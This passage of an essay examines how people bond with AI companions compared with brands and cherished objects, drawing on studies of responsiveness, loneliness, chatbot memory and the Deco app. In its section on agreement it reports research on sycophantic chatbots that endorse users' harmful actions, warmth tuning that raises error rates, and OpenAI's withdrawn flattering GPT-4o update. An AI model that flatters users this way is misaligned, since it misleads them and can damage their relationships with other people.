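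*Brand Insights from Consumer Neuroscience* describes two brain-imaging studies whose results largely challenge the idea that consumers relate to brands much as they relate to people. But even if the brain handles a brand quite differently from a friend, losing the brand could still hurt.

Bengtsson's side seems right about the word "relationship". A customer and a detergent do not have one in the sense that two friends do. Whether reciprocity has to be real is a harder question for chatbots, which at least appear to care. But Fournier's main point holds without the metaphor. The people behind a brand make decisions that can affect a customer's bond with it.

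### New Coke

In April 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced the formula of its main drink with a sweeter one. It had been losing ground to Pepsi, and in blind taste tests more people preferred the new recipe. Many customers protested, and in July the company brought the old drink back as Coca-Cola Classic.

It is hard to say which possession these people had lost. They were attached to the recipe, or to the assurance that the next can would taste like the last, and they had never owned either. They didn't cherish any particular can of the thousands they had drunk, and a can they had kept would still be theirs. Someone who stockpiled the old Coke could only delay the loss.

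The company was acting in its own interest, and it had some reason to think its customers would be pleased, because its tasters had said they liked the new drink better. Their answers showed their attitude toward the drinks. To learn about attachment, the company would have had to find out how people would feel if they could never have the old one again. Thomson and colleagues draw the same distinction. Someone who merely likes a brand will accept a better alternative, while someone strongly attached to it sees it as irreplaceable.

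The protests show that customers can resent an improvement, but not how deeply people mourned, which researchers have since measured for both brands and AI companions. Claudio Alvarez, Danielle Brick and Fournier later interviewed consumers about how their bonds with brands change, and one tension they identified was between the new and the known, according to the Keller Center's *Making the Brand-to-Customer Relationship Work*. Marketers took the episode as a warning against changing a famous brand. Brookes and Lindberg-Repo, in *Customers and brands*, quote the trade magazine *Advertising Age*, which in 2005 still used the words "New Coke" to warn anyone thinking of doing so.

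The episode fits the Captura experiment poorly. Aaker and colleagues name Coca-Cola as an example of a sincere brand. The sincere brand in their experiment never recovered from its mistake, yet Coca-Cola Classic was soon outselling Pepsi. A bond built over decades may be tougher than one built over six weeks. It must also have helped that the company still had the recipe and could give people back exactly what they had lost.

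When the maker of the woman's chatbot replaces its model, she is in much the same position as a Coke drinker in 1985, when Coca-Cola changed its formula. A theory of brands explains much of her complaint because it includes a company that owns what she loves, has its own reasons for changing it and may sincerely believe that the new version is better. Possession attachment alone would not explain her complaint.

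### The same message for everyone

Participants who sent a comment through the "Contact Us" link on Captura's website received a preformatted acknowledgement, whatever they had written. Most dealings with a brand are similarly impersonal. A company may put a customer's name at the top of an email or choose an advertisement based on what she bought last month, but her Coke tastes the same whether or not her mother has just died. If she talks to someone at the company, she is talking to an employee, whom she can tell apart from the brand.

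Products that talk have begun to change this. In *Machine Talk*, Bergner, Hildebrand and Häubl (2023) studied three features of human conversation that a company can build into a chatbot: the two sides take turns, either can start the next turn, and each acknowledges what the other has said by restating it. In four studies, these features made a chatbot seem more human to customers, who then felt closer to the brand it represented. Customers were also more willing to accept its recommendations and to pay more.

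This is good evidence that conversation adds something to a brand relationship, even when the chatbot does little more than take turns and repeat people's words back to them. But the researchers were studying closeness to the brand, which the chatbot represented. With an AI companion, the conversation is the product, and the user may not think about the company until it changes something.

Conversations with a chatbot are also private. Everyone who bought a Coke in May 1985 got the same new drink, so customers could compare their reactions and complain together. Each chatbot user has different conversations, so if the replies to one user become slightly less warm, or encourage her slightly more to keep talking, she may be the only person who can notice.

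## What responsiveness adds to the bond

Captura's customers got the same acknowledgement whatever they wrote. A chatbot, unlike a watch, can offer *responsiveness*, meaning replies that depend on what the person has just said and seem to show understanding and care. Psychologists who study friends and couples think responsiveness is central to how people become close.

### How one disclosure leads to another

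In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver described intimacy as a process that begins when one person discloses something about herself and another person replies. If the reply makes her feel understood, validated and cared for, she feels closer to him and is more likely to tell him something else.

A person can have one of the three feelings without the others. A friend who accurately repeats someone's story back to them but then says they are overreacting has understood them without validating them. When all three feelings are present, people say they *feel heard*.

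Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) apply this model to chatbots in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* and stress that closeness depends on how the person perceives the reply. A woman whose husband loves her may still feel alone if he listens badly, and by the same logic, a machine that feels nothing could make her feel heard.

Suppose the woman who wears her grandmother's watch discloses to her chatbot one night that her brother didn't ring on the anniversary of their grandmother's death. The chatbot replies that it must have been lonely to spend the day remembering their grandmother alone and that anyone would be hurt, then asks whether he usually rings. The remark about loneliness seems to show understanding, because she hadn't used the word. Saying that anyone would be hurt validates her feeling. The question sounds like concern and gives her something to answer. She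 types that he always rings, and then adds something she hadn't planned to tell anyone, that she was sharp with him in March and never apologised.

Now suppose she says the same first sentence to the bear she slept with as a child. The bear is soft and familiar, and holding it may calm her more than the chatbot does. She may even imagine that it understands. But it does not ask about her brother, so if she gets as far as March, she does so by herself, as people sometimes do by writing in a diary.

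Unlike the bear, the chatbot can also misunderstand her. If it had assumed that her brother was dead, she might have felt less understood than if she had typed nothing. Smith and colleagues report that users feel unsupported and disconnected when a reply seems scripted or makes no sense.

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's replies can keep the bond developing. In a three-week study described by Smith and colleagues, people told a chatbot more and felt closer to it when researchers had it disclose more about "itself". But in another three-week study, of an older chatbot called Mitsuku, people disclosed less and liked the chatbot less as time went on. Replies may stop having this effect once they become predictable, much as a comfort toy can lose its appeal.

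### The robot that nodded

Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues, including Reis, tested whether a reply from a machine matters at all (*What robots can teach us about intimacy*, 2016). They asked 102 students in Israel to tell a robot called Travis about something troubling them. Travis was 28 centimetres tall and had no face. The students believed it understood speech, but an operator in another room controlled it.

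Each student spoke in three parts. For half the students, Travis faced forward, swayed gently and nodded, and after each part a tablet showed a sentence such as "You must have gone through a very difficult time". For the other half, Travis stayed still and the tablet only asked them to continue.

On average, students who got the sympathetic version rated the robot 3.23 out of 5 for making them feel understood, validated and cared for, while the others rated it 1.89. Judges who watched the recordings without knowing what the experiment was for saw more smiling, eye contact and leaning forward when the robot was responsive. Students were also keener to have the responsive robot with them during something stressful, such as dental treatment, though the averages were only 2.20 and 1.79 out of 5.

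In a second experiment, 74 single students told the robot Travis about a good date and then recorded a video introducing themselves to potential partners. Those whose robot had been responsive thought they came across as more attractive. Birnbaum and colleagues liken this to having a secure base, but self-ratings made a few minutes after one conversation are weak evidence for that comparison.

Neither experiment included a neutral robot. The researchers compare the still robot's behaviour to giving someone "the cold shoulder", so some of the difference may come from people feeling snubbed. In the first experiment, the reply changed how students felt about the robot, but they revealed about as much to one robot as to the other, perhaps because their instructions told them what to talk about.

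### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

Chatbots no longer need a hidden human operator. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot called Jessie.

One experiment compared talking to a chatbot with talking to another person online, talking to a chatbot that posed as a person, using YouTube, and doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about seven points among people who talked to the chatbot and by about the same among those who talked to a person. It rose by five points among people who did nothing, and YouTube made no reliable difference.

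The researchers recruited 601 people but excluded 305 for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question. They report that the results held when they included them. The groups they analysed had only 32 to 58 members, too few to establish that a chatbot works as well as a person.

Journaling is more like confiding in a teddy bear than watching YouTube or doing nothing is, because the writer discloses something and gets no reply. In the published version of the research, chatting reduced loneliness more than journaling did, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary.

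Another of the experiments, with 1,381 people, comes closest to isolating which qualities of a reply help. All the participants talked to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers varied its instructions. One version, called Jessie, was caring and friendly. A general assistant helped with any topic but in formal, unemotional language. A limited assistant converted units, did arithmetic, corrected grammar and declined everything else.

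| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessie | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| General assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
| Limited assistant | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

The general assistant answered what people typed, which helped a little, but most of the benefit came only when the reply also seemed to show care. How heard people felt accounted for more of Jessie's advantage than how competent they thought the chatbot was.

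Jessie had other advantages, though. It had a human name, and people saw "Jessie is writing" while they waited. The assistants displayed a request to wait while they processed the message, and a note under each reply identified it as generated by an AI system. People also rated how heard they felt at the same time as their loneliness, so anyone the chat had cheered up may have given more favorable answers to both.

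### The same reply under another name

If a caring reply comforts people because they think somebody is behind the words, it should lose its effect once they learn that a machine wrote it. Researchers can test this by labeling the same reply as written by a person or by a machine.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and sent each of them a reply written by either a person or an AI system. Each reply was labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

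Other experiments show a similar penalty. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice slightly more empathic, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when it was labelled as written by a human rather than by AI. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI no more empathic than advice labelled as AI's alone. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe another study in which people found a supposedly human reply less empathetic the more they suspected that its author had used AI to edit it.

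Sometimes the penalty doesn't appear. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner who was more or less supportive. The partner's style affected how people felt afterwards, but whether they believed the partner was human did not.

Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine distressing events, such as a father's sudden death, and choose either a human or an AI system to console them, knowing which was which. In the first study, participants chose the human 57% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies almost a point higher on a seven-point scale. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. When the researchers used better human replies, some written by trained crisis responders, the AI's lead shrank to about a fifth of a point.

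Children valued the Queen's goblet more for what they believed about its past than for anything they could see or touch. Nearly the reverse is true of replies, where the wording can matter much more than beliefs about the source, which make a modest difference. However, the experiments mostly tested single messages from a source the reader had no history with. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot for two years may care a good deal about which one is answering.

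### A stranger does better

Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia expected a supportive chatbot to ease loneliness about as well as a fellow student. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam every day, texting another new student, or writing one sentence a day about what they had done. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for Sam's users, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam eased loneliness no more than writing the daily sentence did.

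The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in. When they analysed the conversations, they found more empathy in its messages than in the students'. Sam also eased people's bad moods. Li compares it to a painkiller in an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

Sam's users may have lacked someone to look after. They expressed less empathy to Sam than other students did to their human partners, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite you to something. The researchers point out, in a passage Fisher quotes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, that a message from someone with midterms to study for shows that they made time for you. Sam's messages couldn't show this because Sam was always available.

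The comparison was not quite fair to Sam. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. Fisher adds that the researchers told Sam not to press students to disclose, though disclosure is half of the intimacy process. De Freitas questions whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, but Li told Hepburn that it did.

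None of this explains away the finding that, over two weeks, receiving a sympathetic reply every day reduced loneliness no more than receiving no reply. This should make us less confident in what 15 minutes with Jessie shows.

But people can be attached to something that doesn't make them less lonely. After the study ended, Li's team left the chat rooms open for a week and tracked who came back. A third of the students with human partners did, along with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the diarists. The groups were small, and coming back during that week doesn't establish a bond, but students who had been getting replies returned more often than those who had been keeping a diary.

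### Robots that react but don't talk

Between the bear and the chatbot are machines that react without conversation, and people get attached to some of those too.

A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, turns when it hits a chair but hardly reacts to its owner. Ja-Young Sung and her colleagues nevertheless found in 2007 that some owners named their Roombas and described them as having a sex and a personality. People do the same with cars, so the Roomba adds little to the bond people already form with unresponsive objects.

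Paro, a robot seal covered in soft fur, moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it. Birnbaum and colleagues cite a study in which older people at a centre with a Paro became less stressed and talked more to one another. The best test of what Paro's reactions contribute is a 2017 Australian trial by Wendy Moyle and her colleagues. They gave some care-home residents with dementia a working Paro, gave others a Paro with its robotics switched off, and left a third group with their usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one, but it did not reliably do more for their mood or agitation. Much of the comfort seems to have come from having something soft to hold.

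AIBO, the robot dog that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006, responded to its owner's voice and touch. In 2003 Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman published a study of more than 6,000 posts by owners in online forums. About six in ten of the owners wrote about AIBO as though it had mental states, and about as many described some kind of social rapport with it. Only 12% wrote as though it had any moral standing, such as a right to decent treatment. Many owners apparently enjoyed AIBO as a companion without thinking they owed it anything.

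Sony stopped repairing its robot dogs in 2014. Owners turned to independent engineers, who used parts from robots beyond repair. From 2015, a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo held funerals for the dogs that had supplied the parts. Priests chanted over rows of plastic dogs, each tagged with its owner's name.

The AIBO funerals are weak evidence that the robot's reactions created a new kind of bond. Japanese temples have long held services for dolls and broken sewing needles, which don't respond to people. The owners were also in the same position as anyone whose cherished object has broken and can't be repaired.

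The evidence on whether robot pets reduce loneliness is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite reviews that found no significant benefit, as well as more promising results with older adults.

From the Roomba to AIBO, then, the change looks gradual. Machines that react more hold people's attention for longer and seem more alive, but the account of possessions can still explain people's attachment to them. Language makes a sharper difference. Paro will respond if the woman strokes it while she talks about her brother, but it would respond the same way if she were reading out a shopping list. To seem to understand her, a machine has to give a reply that fits what she said.

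Even a simple program can make some people feel understood. ELIZA, the first chatbot, did this in 1966 by rephrasing what users typed, and some asked for time alone with it.

### Is it only easier projection?

All these findings are consistent with the view that users project a person onto the chatbot, much as the castaway in *Cast Away* does with Wilson the volleyball. On this view, people are ready to find a mind almost anywhere, and a chatbot makes it easier because it answers.

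Some of the evidence supports this. Birnbaum and colleagues kept their unresponsive robot still because they feared that some people would take any movement as a response, even a movement away from them. The responsive robot's sympathetic sentences came from a stock list, with slight adjustments. Some chatbots are also designed to mirror their users. Smith and colleagues describe one called AutoPal, which becomes more extroverted when a user says she is an extrovert. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* warns that talking to a chatbot can become "an echo of one's own scripts".

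Projection may well explain why people credit a chatbot with understanding, but it doesn't explain why one chatbot makes them feel heard and another does not. De Freitas and colleagues assigned people to chatbots at random, so those who got Jessie should have been no more inclined to project than those who got the general assistant. Yet they felt heard nearly three times as much. Jessie may have been easier to project onto, but that explanation would still depend on what Jessie did, whereas an explanation of attachment to the bear can be almost entirely about its owner.

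The woman's chatbot also asked a question that hadn't occurred to her. She connected her brother's silence with their quarrel only after it asked whether he usually rang. With the bear, she supplies both sides of the conversation, so she would have had to think of the question herself.

So the comparison with a cherished object doesn't fully fit how the bond forms, even if the chatbot has no mind. This problem is limited, because the experiments measured feelings after minutes or weeks, too soon for anyone to become attached to Jessie the way people are attached to a watch. But they do show that something outside the user can drive the process by which people usually become close.

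### Why agreement is not enough

A toy that says "I love you" whenever a child squeezes it isn't responsive, because it says the same thing whatever the child has done. A chatbot that takes its user's side in every quarrel has the same defect, but it is much harder to notice because the wording changes each time.

If a chatbot understands someone, its reply would have been different had she said something different. Suppose the woman had told the story as her brother would, as a man whose sister snapped at him and never apologised. If the chatbot would also have told him that he was entirely in the right, it was not tracking what happened between them. Validation doesn't require agreement. A good friend could tell her that of course she is hurt, and that her brother may still be hurt about March.

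Flattery can feel like being heard. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and her colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. After talking to a flattering model, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

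Warmth can make a model less reliable. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and reported in 2025 that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad, which is when people are most likely to want a warm reply.

People sometimes prefer a less positive conversation partner. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants talked for 20 minutes to a person, either face to face or online, or to Replika. The conversations with Replika were the most positive in tone, but people liked the human partners more and found them more responsive. They suggest that approval is worth more from someone who might have withheld it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* makes the related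 point that an agreeable chatbot removes the risk of saying something the other person won't like.

A pleasant conversation with a chatbot may not do a person much good. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 12,365 French adults, in which people who talked with "sometimes sycophantic" chatbots enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier than the control group. The trial doesn't show that flattery was the cause.

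Companies can also make a chatbot more flattering without intending to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it praised almost anything they typed. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, such as the thumbs-up users give to replies they like. The flattery was so crude that people posted examples online and laughed at them. Milder flattery would be harder for the woman to catch, because she sees only the reply to her own side of the story.

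## What memory and shared history add to the bond

A woman tells her chatbot that she was sharp with her brother in March. A month later, in a different conversation, she asks it to help plan her birthday dinner, and it asks whether he is coming. The question may please or annoy her, but it depends on what she typed in the earlier conversation. Attachment to a watch also grows out of a shared past, so any difference must lie in where that past is kept and who can use it.

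### How one remark reaches a later conversation

A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Talking to the model does not normally change it. Each time the woman sends a message, the app gives the model the conversation so far and the company's instructions. The model writes its reply from this text, which is called its *context*. Her remark about March stays in the context until the conversation ends or grows too long to fit. A new conversation starts without the remark unless the app has saved it and adds it to the new context.

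In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) describe how their company's telephone agent for older patients remembers them between calls. After each call, a language model reads the transcript alongside its existing notes on the patient. It updates notes that have changed, deletes obsolete ones, writes new ones and discards anything too sensitive, such as passwords. At the next call, the system puts all the patient's notes into the context, and the model decides whether to mention any of them. For example, if a patient once asked about tracking her weight, the agent may later suggest that she weigh herself every day.

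In the woman's case, the note might be "User argued with her brother in March and has not apologised." That leaves out most of what she typed. The system does nothing with the note until she mentions her birthday. The software then searches for relevant notes and adds this one to the context, and the model produces its question about dinner.

An AI system's memory of a user's quarrel with her brother can fail at any stage. The system may never store the quarrel, or may store a wrong version, such as that the two are estranged. It may store a correct note and fail to retrieve it. If she has since apologised by phone, the note is out of date until she mentions the call. Even when the system retrieves a correct note, the model may invent details of the quarrel or attribute it to the wrong person.

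Users run into most of these problems. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 people who used AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One participant had to correct a chatbot that had made up a romantic past for a fictional character. Another said a chatbot had put their own academic details into materials about somebody else.

### What current products keep

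When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it was a list of saved facts. The system added to it mostly when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) compares this to talking to someone who "took a few notes" and forgot everything else. Since April 2025, a background process called dreaming has also drawn on past conversations. The 2026 version updates stored memories as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Without these updates, a user who is back home and wants a takeaway may get a list of restaurants in Singapore.

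ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's own test of factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The newer system still failed about one time in six.

Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may leave things out. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the topic less likely to come up but doesn't delete the source. Deleting a conversation may also leave a separate memory the system created from it. So the woman could delete the conversation about March and still get a question about her brother.

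Companion products use much the same memory machinery as assistants, but for a different purpose. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares the two kinds of system, found that companions keep a history of the relationship more explicitly than assistants do. The instructions for one companion, Miru, cover the user's emotional triggers, habits and growing familiarity. In another system, a component called Ombre Brain makes memories fade. This can seem natural, but a scoring formula determines which memories are lost.

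Replika users can read only the last four months of their conversations, but Replika's *Is the chat history infinite* says that the companion keeps everything it has learned since the beginning. The companion may therefore bring up something from a conversation the user can no longer read.

### What a keepsake holds

When the woman picks up her grandmother's watch, she remembers her grandmother winding it. The watch prompts a memory she already has. Someone who didn't know the family could learn almost nothing about her from its worn strap and scratches. If she forgot her grandmother, she couldn't learn from the watch who had owned it, and a relative would have to tell her.

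The chatbot's notes don't depend on her memory in this way. If she forgot the quarrel, they would still be there, and the software could use them in a reply. Anyone else with access could read them too.

A keepsake can catch its owner off guard, as when someone opens a dead parent's wardrobe, but only an AI companion can select the moment to bring up the past. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed had been in a low mood, and two days later, while they were happily singing karaoke, their companion asked "are you okay?" Another asked for something iced, and the companion advised against cold drinks because of an earlier preference.

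Unlike a watch, an AI companion can also have a wrong or outdated impression of its user. One user in the same interviews complained, as people do about their parents, that the companion "still thinks I am very guarded" however openly they talked.

### Is it only a diary?

Someone who defends the comparison could object that a diary is a better example than a watch. A diary holds facts about its owner, and it's hard to think of a possession with a better claim to be part of the extended self. On this reading, the chatbot's memory is a diary that the woman wrote without noticing, and when it comforts her to find her life there, she is responding to part of herself.

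Some evidence supports this reading, since most of the material in one sample of ChatGPT's saved memories came from the users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories saved from conversations with people who donated their data. An AI judge rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, and another 14% as reasonable inferences. Some of the rest may have come from uploaded files that the judge could not see.

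Users seldom decided what ChatGPT recorded. Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", and found an explicit request behind only 4% of the memories. The search could have missed some indirect requests, though hardly enough to change the result. About half the memories contained something psychological, such as a wish, a belief or a fear of failure. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That's a fair guess, but a diary doesn't usually contain guesses about its owner made by someone or something else.

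The study covers the older list of saved memories. The newer background process needs even less prompting, so it probably makes the product less like a diary.

Belk argues that digital possessions feel like part of us because we feel we control them. Users do have some control over an AI system's memory, and several people interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) deleted particular conversations to shape what their companion "knew" about them. But people behave this way toward an acquaintance whose opinion they care about, whereas someone who tears a page out of her diary is hiding it from a future reader rather than from the diary itself.

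Comparing saved memories to a diary works for a user who checks and edits the list like a notebook. It works less well once the system uses the notes to decide what to tell her next. The list is then better compared to a doctor's file, which records what the patient said in the doctor's words and which the doctor consults before speaking to her. Few patients would call that file part of who they are, even if every line of it is accurate.

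### Does being remembered bring people closer?

The experiments offer little support for the idea that memory deepens the bond. This is surprising, because being remembered is a large part of being known.

In the most direct test, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions. One had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third had neither. People rated the first two versions as much more personalised than the third.

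People whose chatbot remembered what they had told it did not feel closer to it. Closeness rose over the five days at about the same rate in every group, and averaged 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without any personal information. People with the remembering chatbot also did not report disclosing more, or find it reliably more or less creepy. The number of disclosures the researchers counted in the transcripts did rise faster with memory, which would mean that people were telling the chatbot more without feeling that they were. But that analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the group averages was not quite statistically significant.

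A longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), produced a similar result. About 2,000 British adults talked to an AI system every weekday for four weeks. Giving the system access to past conversations made people see it more as a friend than a tool, according to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the trial. It did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the system.

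Field data are harder to interpret. Sanz Ausin and colleagues analysed 4,415 calls between their telephone agent and patients, and found that calls were about two and a half minutes longer for each additional memory the agent used, but patients were no more satisfied. Longer calls also give the agent more chances to use memories, and among calls that patients completed, the difference shrank to about half a minute. The agent used memories in only 250 calls, no doubt partly because most patients had only one call and there was nothing to remember.

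The people in Akbulut and colleagues' control group remembered the previous days with their chatbot, though it didn't. That one-sided history was enough for closeness to grow, as it is with a watch. On the evidence so far, responsiveness does more than memory to distinguish how people bond with AI from how they bond with objects.

The interviews explain why users nevertheless care about memory. One of Guo and colleagues' participants was pleased when a companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet. Another liked it when a character in a role-play put her hand in his pocket, repeating an earlier gesture, without announcing that he remembered. "If he can remember on his own, I feel more immersed," said a third. Such moments have little chance to arise in five days of conversation on assigned topics. But the interviewees were committed users, one of whom had been attached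 to the same character for six or seven years, so their accounts are poor evidence of what memory does for people in general.

The same interviews show how easily an AI companion can misuse an accurate memory. One kept returning to a painful experience after the user had tried to change the subject. Another interrupted a life-or-death scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. A third made so much of a green agate watch that a user had given a character that the detail lost its charm. A friend with the same memories would usually have known when not to mention them.

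Some people may also find it easier to talk to something that forgets. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) presented a chatbot to participants as either a familiar companion or a stranger. The familiar chatbot seemed more or less intrusive when it asked about emotions, depending on whether those questions came before or after factual ones. One participant who had talked about emotions with the stranger described "a strong sense of friendship".

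### A companion built on a cherished object

These studies gave people an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas *Deco* started with an object its participants already loved. That makes *Deco* the closest thing to a direct test of how attachment to a cherished object combines with attachment to an AI.

The researchers first interviewed nine adults who each had an object that mattered to them. One had a stuffed dog that her partner had made in memory of her dead miniature pinscher. Five of the nine would not have accepted a substitute for their object. A sixth, who had a plush aubergine, would have accepted a substitute of the same shape, and the other three valued their object as a link to a story or to another person. Most of the nine did not want their object to become a clever assistant. Seven found the idea of it speaking in an articulate voice eerie, and one preferred his toy seal to stay endearingly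 ignorant. Seven also wanted their object to have its own memories, including of things it did while they were out.

The app, Deco, turns photographs of a cherished object into a small animated character. It keeps a diary of the character's imaginary days and shows speech bubbles beside the real object when the owner points the phone's camera at it. Owners can also add stories and photographs from before they had the app, which Deco rewrites as the character's first-person memories. The object then appears to share its owner's memories, whereas a watch can only prompt them.

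In the laboratory, 25 people tried Deco and a second companion for about half an hour each, in varying order. Both ran on the same language model and could chat and remember. Participants set up the second companion by choosing a ready-made character and giving it a name, traits and a backstory. This companion had no continuing link to an object. Participants rated both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Deco | Companion without an object |
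|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 6.01 | 3.87 |
| Emotional bond | 5.80 | 3.36 |
| Consistency of character | 6.13 | 4.95 |
| Seems to have memories of its own and shared ones | 5.72 | 3.69 |

Of the 25 participants, 24 preferred Deco. Both companions could talk, so the experiment cannot show what talking adds, but it does suggest that an object's history still matters once the bond involves an AI system. One participant associated Deco with their 13-year-old self at boarding school and called it "irreplaceable because the past is closed". The other companion had only present qualities, which they thought they could find elsewhere.

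Deco differed from the second companion in several ways, including the camera link and the likeness to the real object, so history may not account for the whole gap. Twelve people based the second companion's backstory on their real memories of the object, and they still felt closer to Deco. Telling an AI system about a shared past apparently created less closeness than connecting it to the object that had been part of that past. However, everyone in the study already had a cherished object, and seven had taken part in the design interviews, so the participants may have been unusually receptive.

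The only participant who preferred the other companion had brought a blanket and could think of only three sentences of backstory for it. The companion based on a bag reported that it was protecting its owner's earphones, which was realistic but rather dull. Six people thought the companion without an object had more of a life of its own. Some participants, including one who said "It lives because I lived," saw Deco as an extension of themselves, as Belk would have predicted.

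Seventeen of the 25 then used Deco at home for a week. On average, they looked at the diary about 41 times and sent messages about 24 times. As the week went on, they asked fewer questions about who the companion was and told it more about their own lives. The strength of the bond was not clearly related to how much they used the app, although with 17 people only a strong relation would have been visible. Participants attributed the bond to moments such as getting support during a family argument.

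Twelve of the 17 said that the app had changed how they saw or treated the physical object, and several said the object felt more alive. One wanted to touch her plush toy more than ever. Sixteen knew that the companion was an AI system and still experienced it as alive. Well-being rose slightly over the week and loneliness did not reliably change, but the study had no comparison group, so neither result is strong evidence about the app's effects.

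### Would a copy do?

One woman in the home study asked what she would do if her companion, Muchibi, disappeared. The researchers helped participants export their conversations and diaries before the app became unavailable. Muchibi's physical form would still be on her shelf, but most AI companions have no physical form, and everything that makes each one distinct is data.

A chatbot's *persona*, the consistent character it presents, comes from its model, its instructions and its stored memories. A company can copy all of these exactly, whereas Hood and Bloom used a conjurer's cabinet to make children think their toys had been copied. The woman might well not mind learning that the company had moved her chatbot to new computers overnight and erased the old files, but she would mind if someone copied her grandmother's watch and destroyed the original.

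The usual reasons for refusing a duplicate do not easily apply to a chatbot. The woman's grandmother wore the original watch, not the copy. But the woman has not been talking to one continuous object, because a different machine may compute each reply from whatever text the software supplies. There is therefore no original object to prefer over a copy, and no surface on which anyone could have left a trace. The children who saw a duplicated hamster thought its body had been copied better than its memories, whereas a chatbot has no body and its memories are copied perfectly.

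If that is right, the chatbot is not a cherished object in the strict sense, since its owner would swap it for an identical one. Yet she would refuse a new account with the same company, because the chatbot there would have no record of March. She values a particular character and history, regardless of where the files are stored.

Some cherished possessions can also be copied. If the woman had a voicemail from her grandmother, she would be content with a perfect copy and devastated to lose the last one. So being able to copy an AI system's files does not by itself put the system outside the study of possessions. But two copies of a voicemail stay the same, whereas if the company ran two copies of her chatbot and let a stranger talk to one, they would begin to differ at the first reply. She would presumably regard the one she kept talking to as hers and be unhappy that the other one had her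 secrets.

This is a guess about how users would react. An experiment like Hood and Bloom's, with a copied persona in place of the toy, could test it. For now, she could not make the copy herself, because although she may be able to export her conversations, the company keeps the model.

### What has to stay the same

A company can also change a chatbot's model while keeping every stored memory. Whether users would then regard it as the same chatbot depends on what people think makes someone the same individual. Many philosophers since John Locke have thought that memory does.

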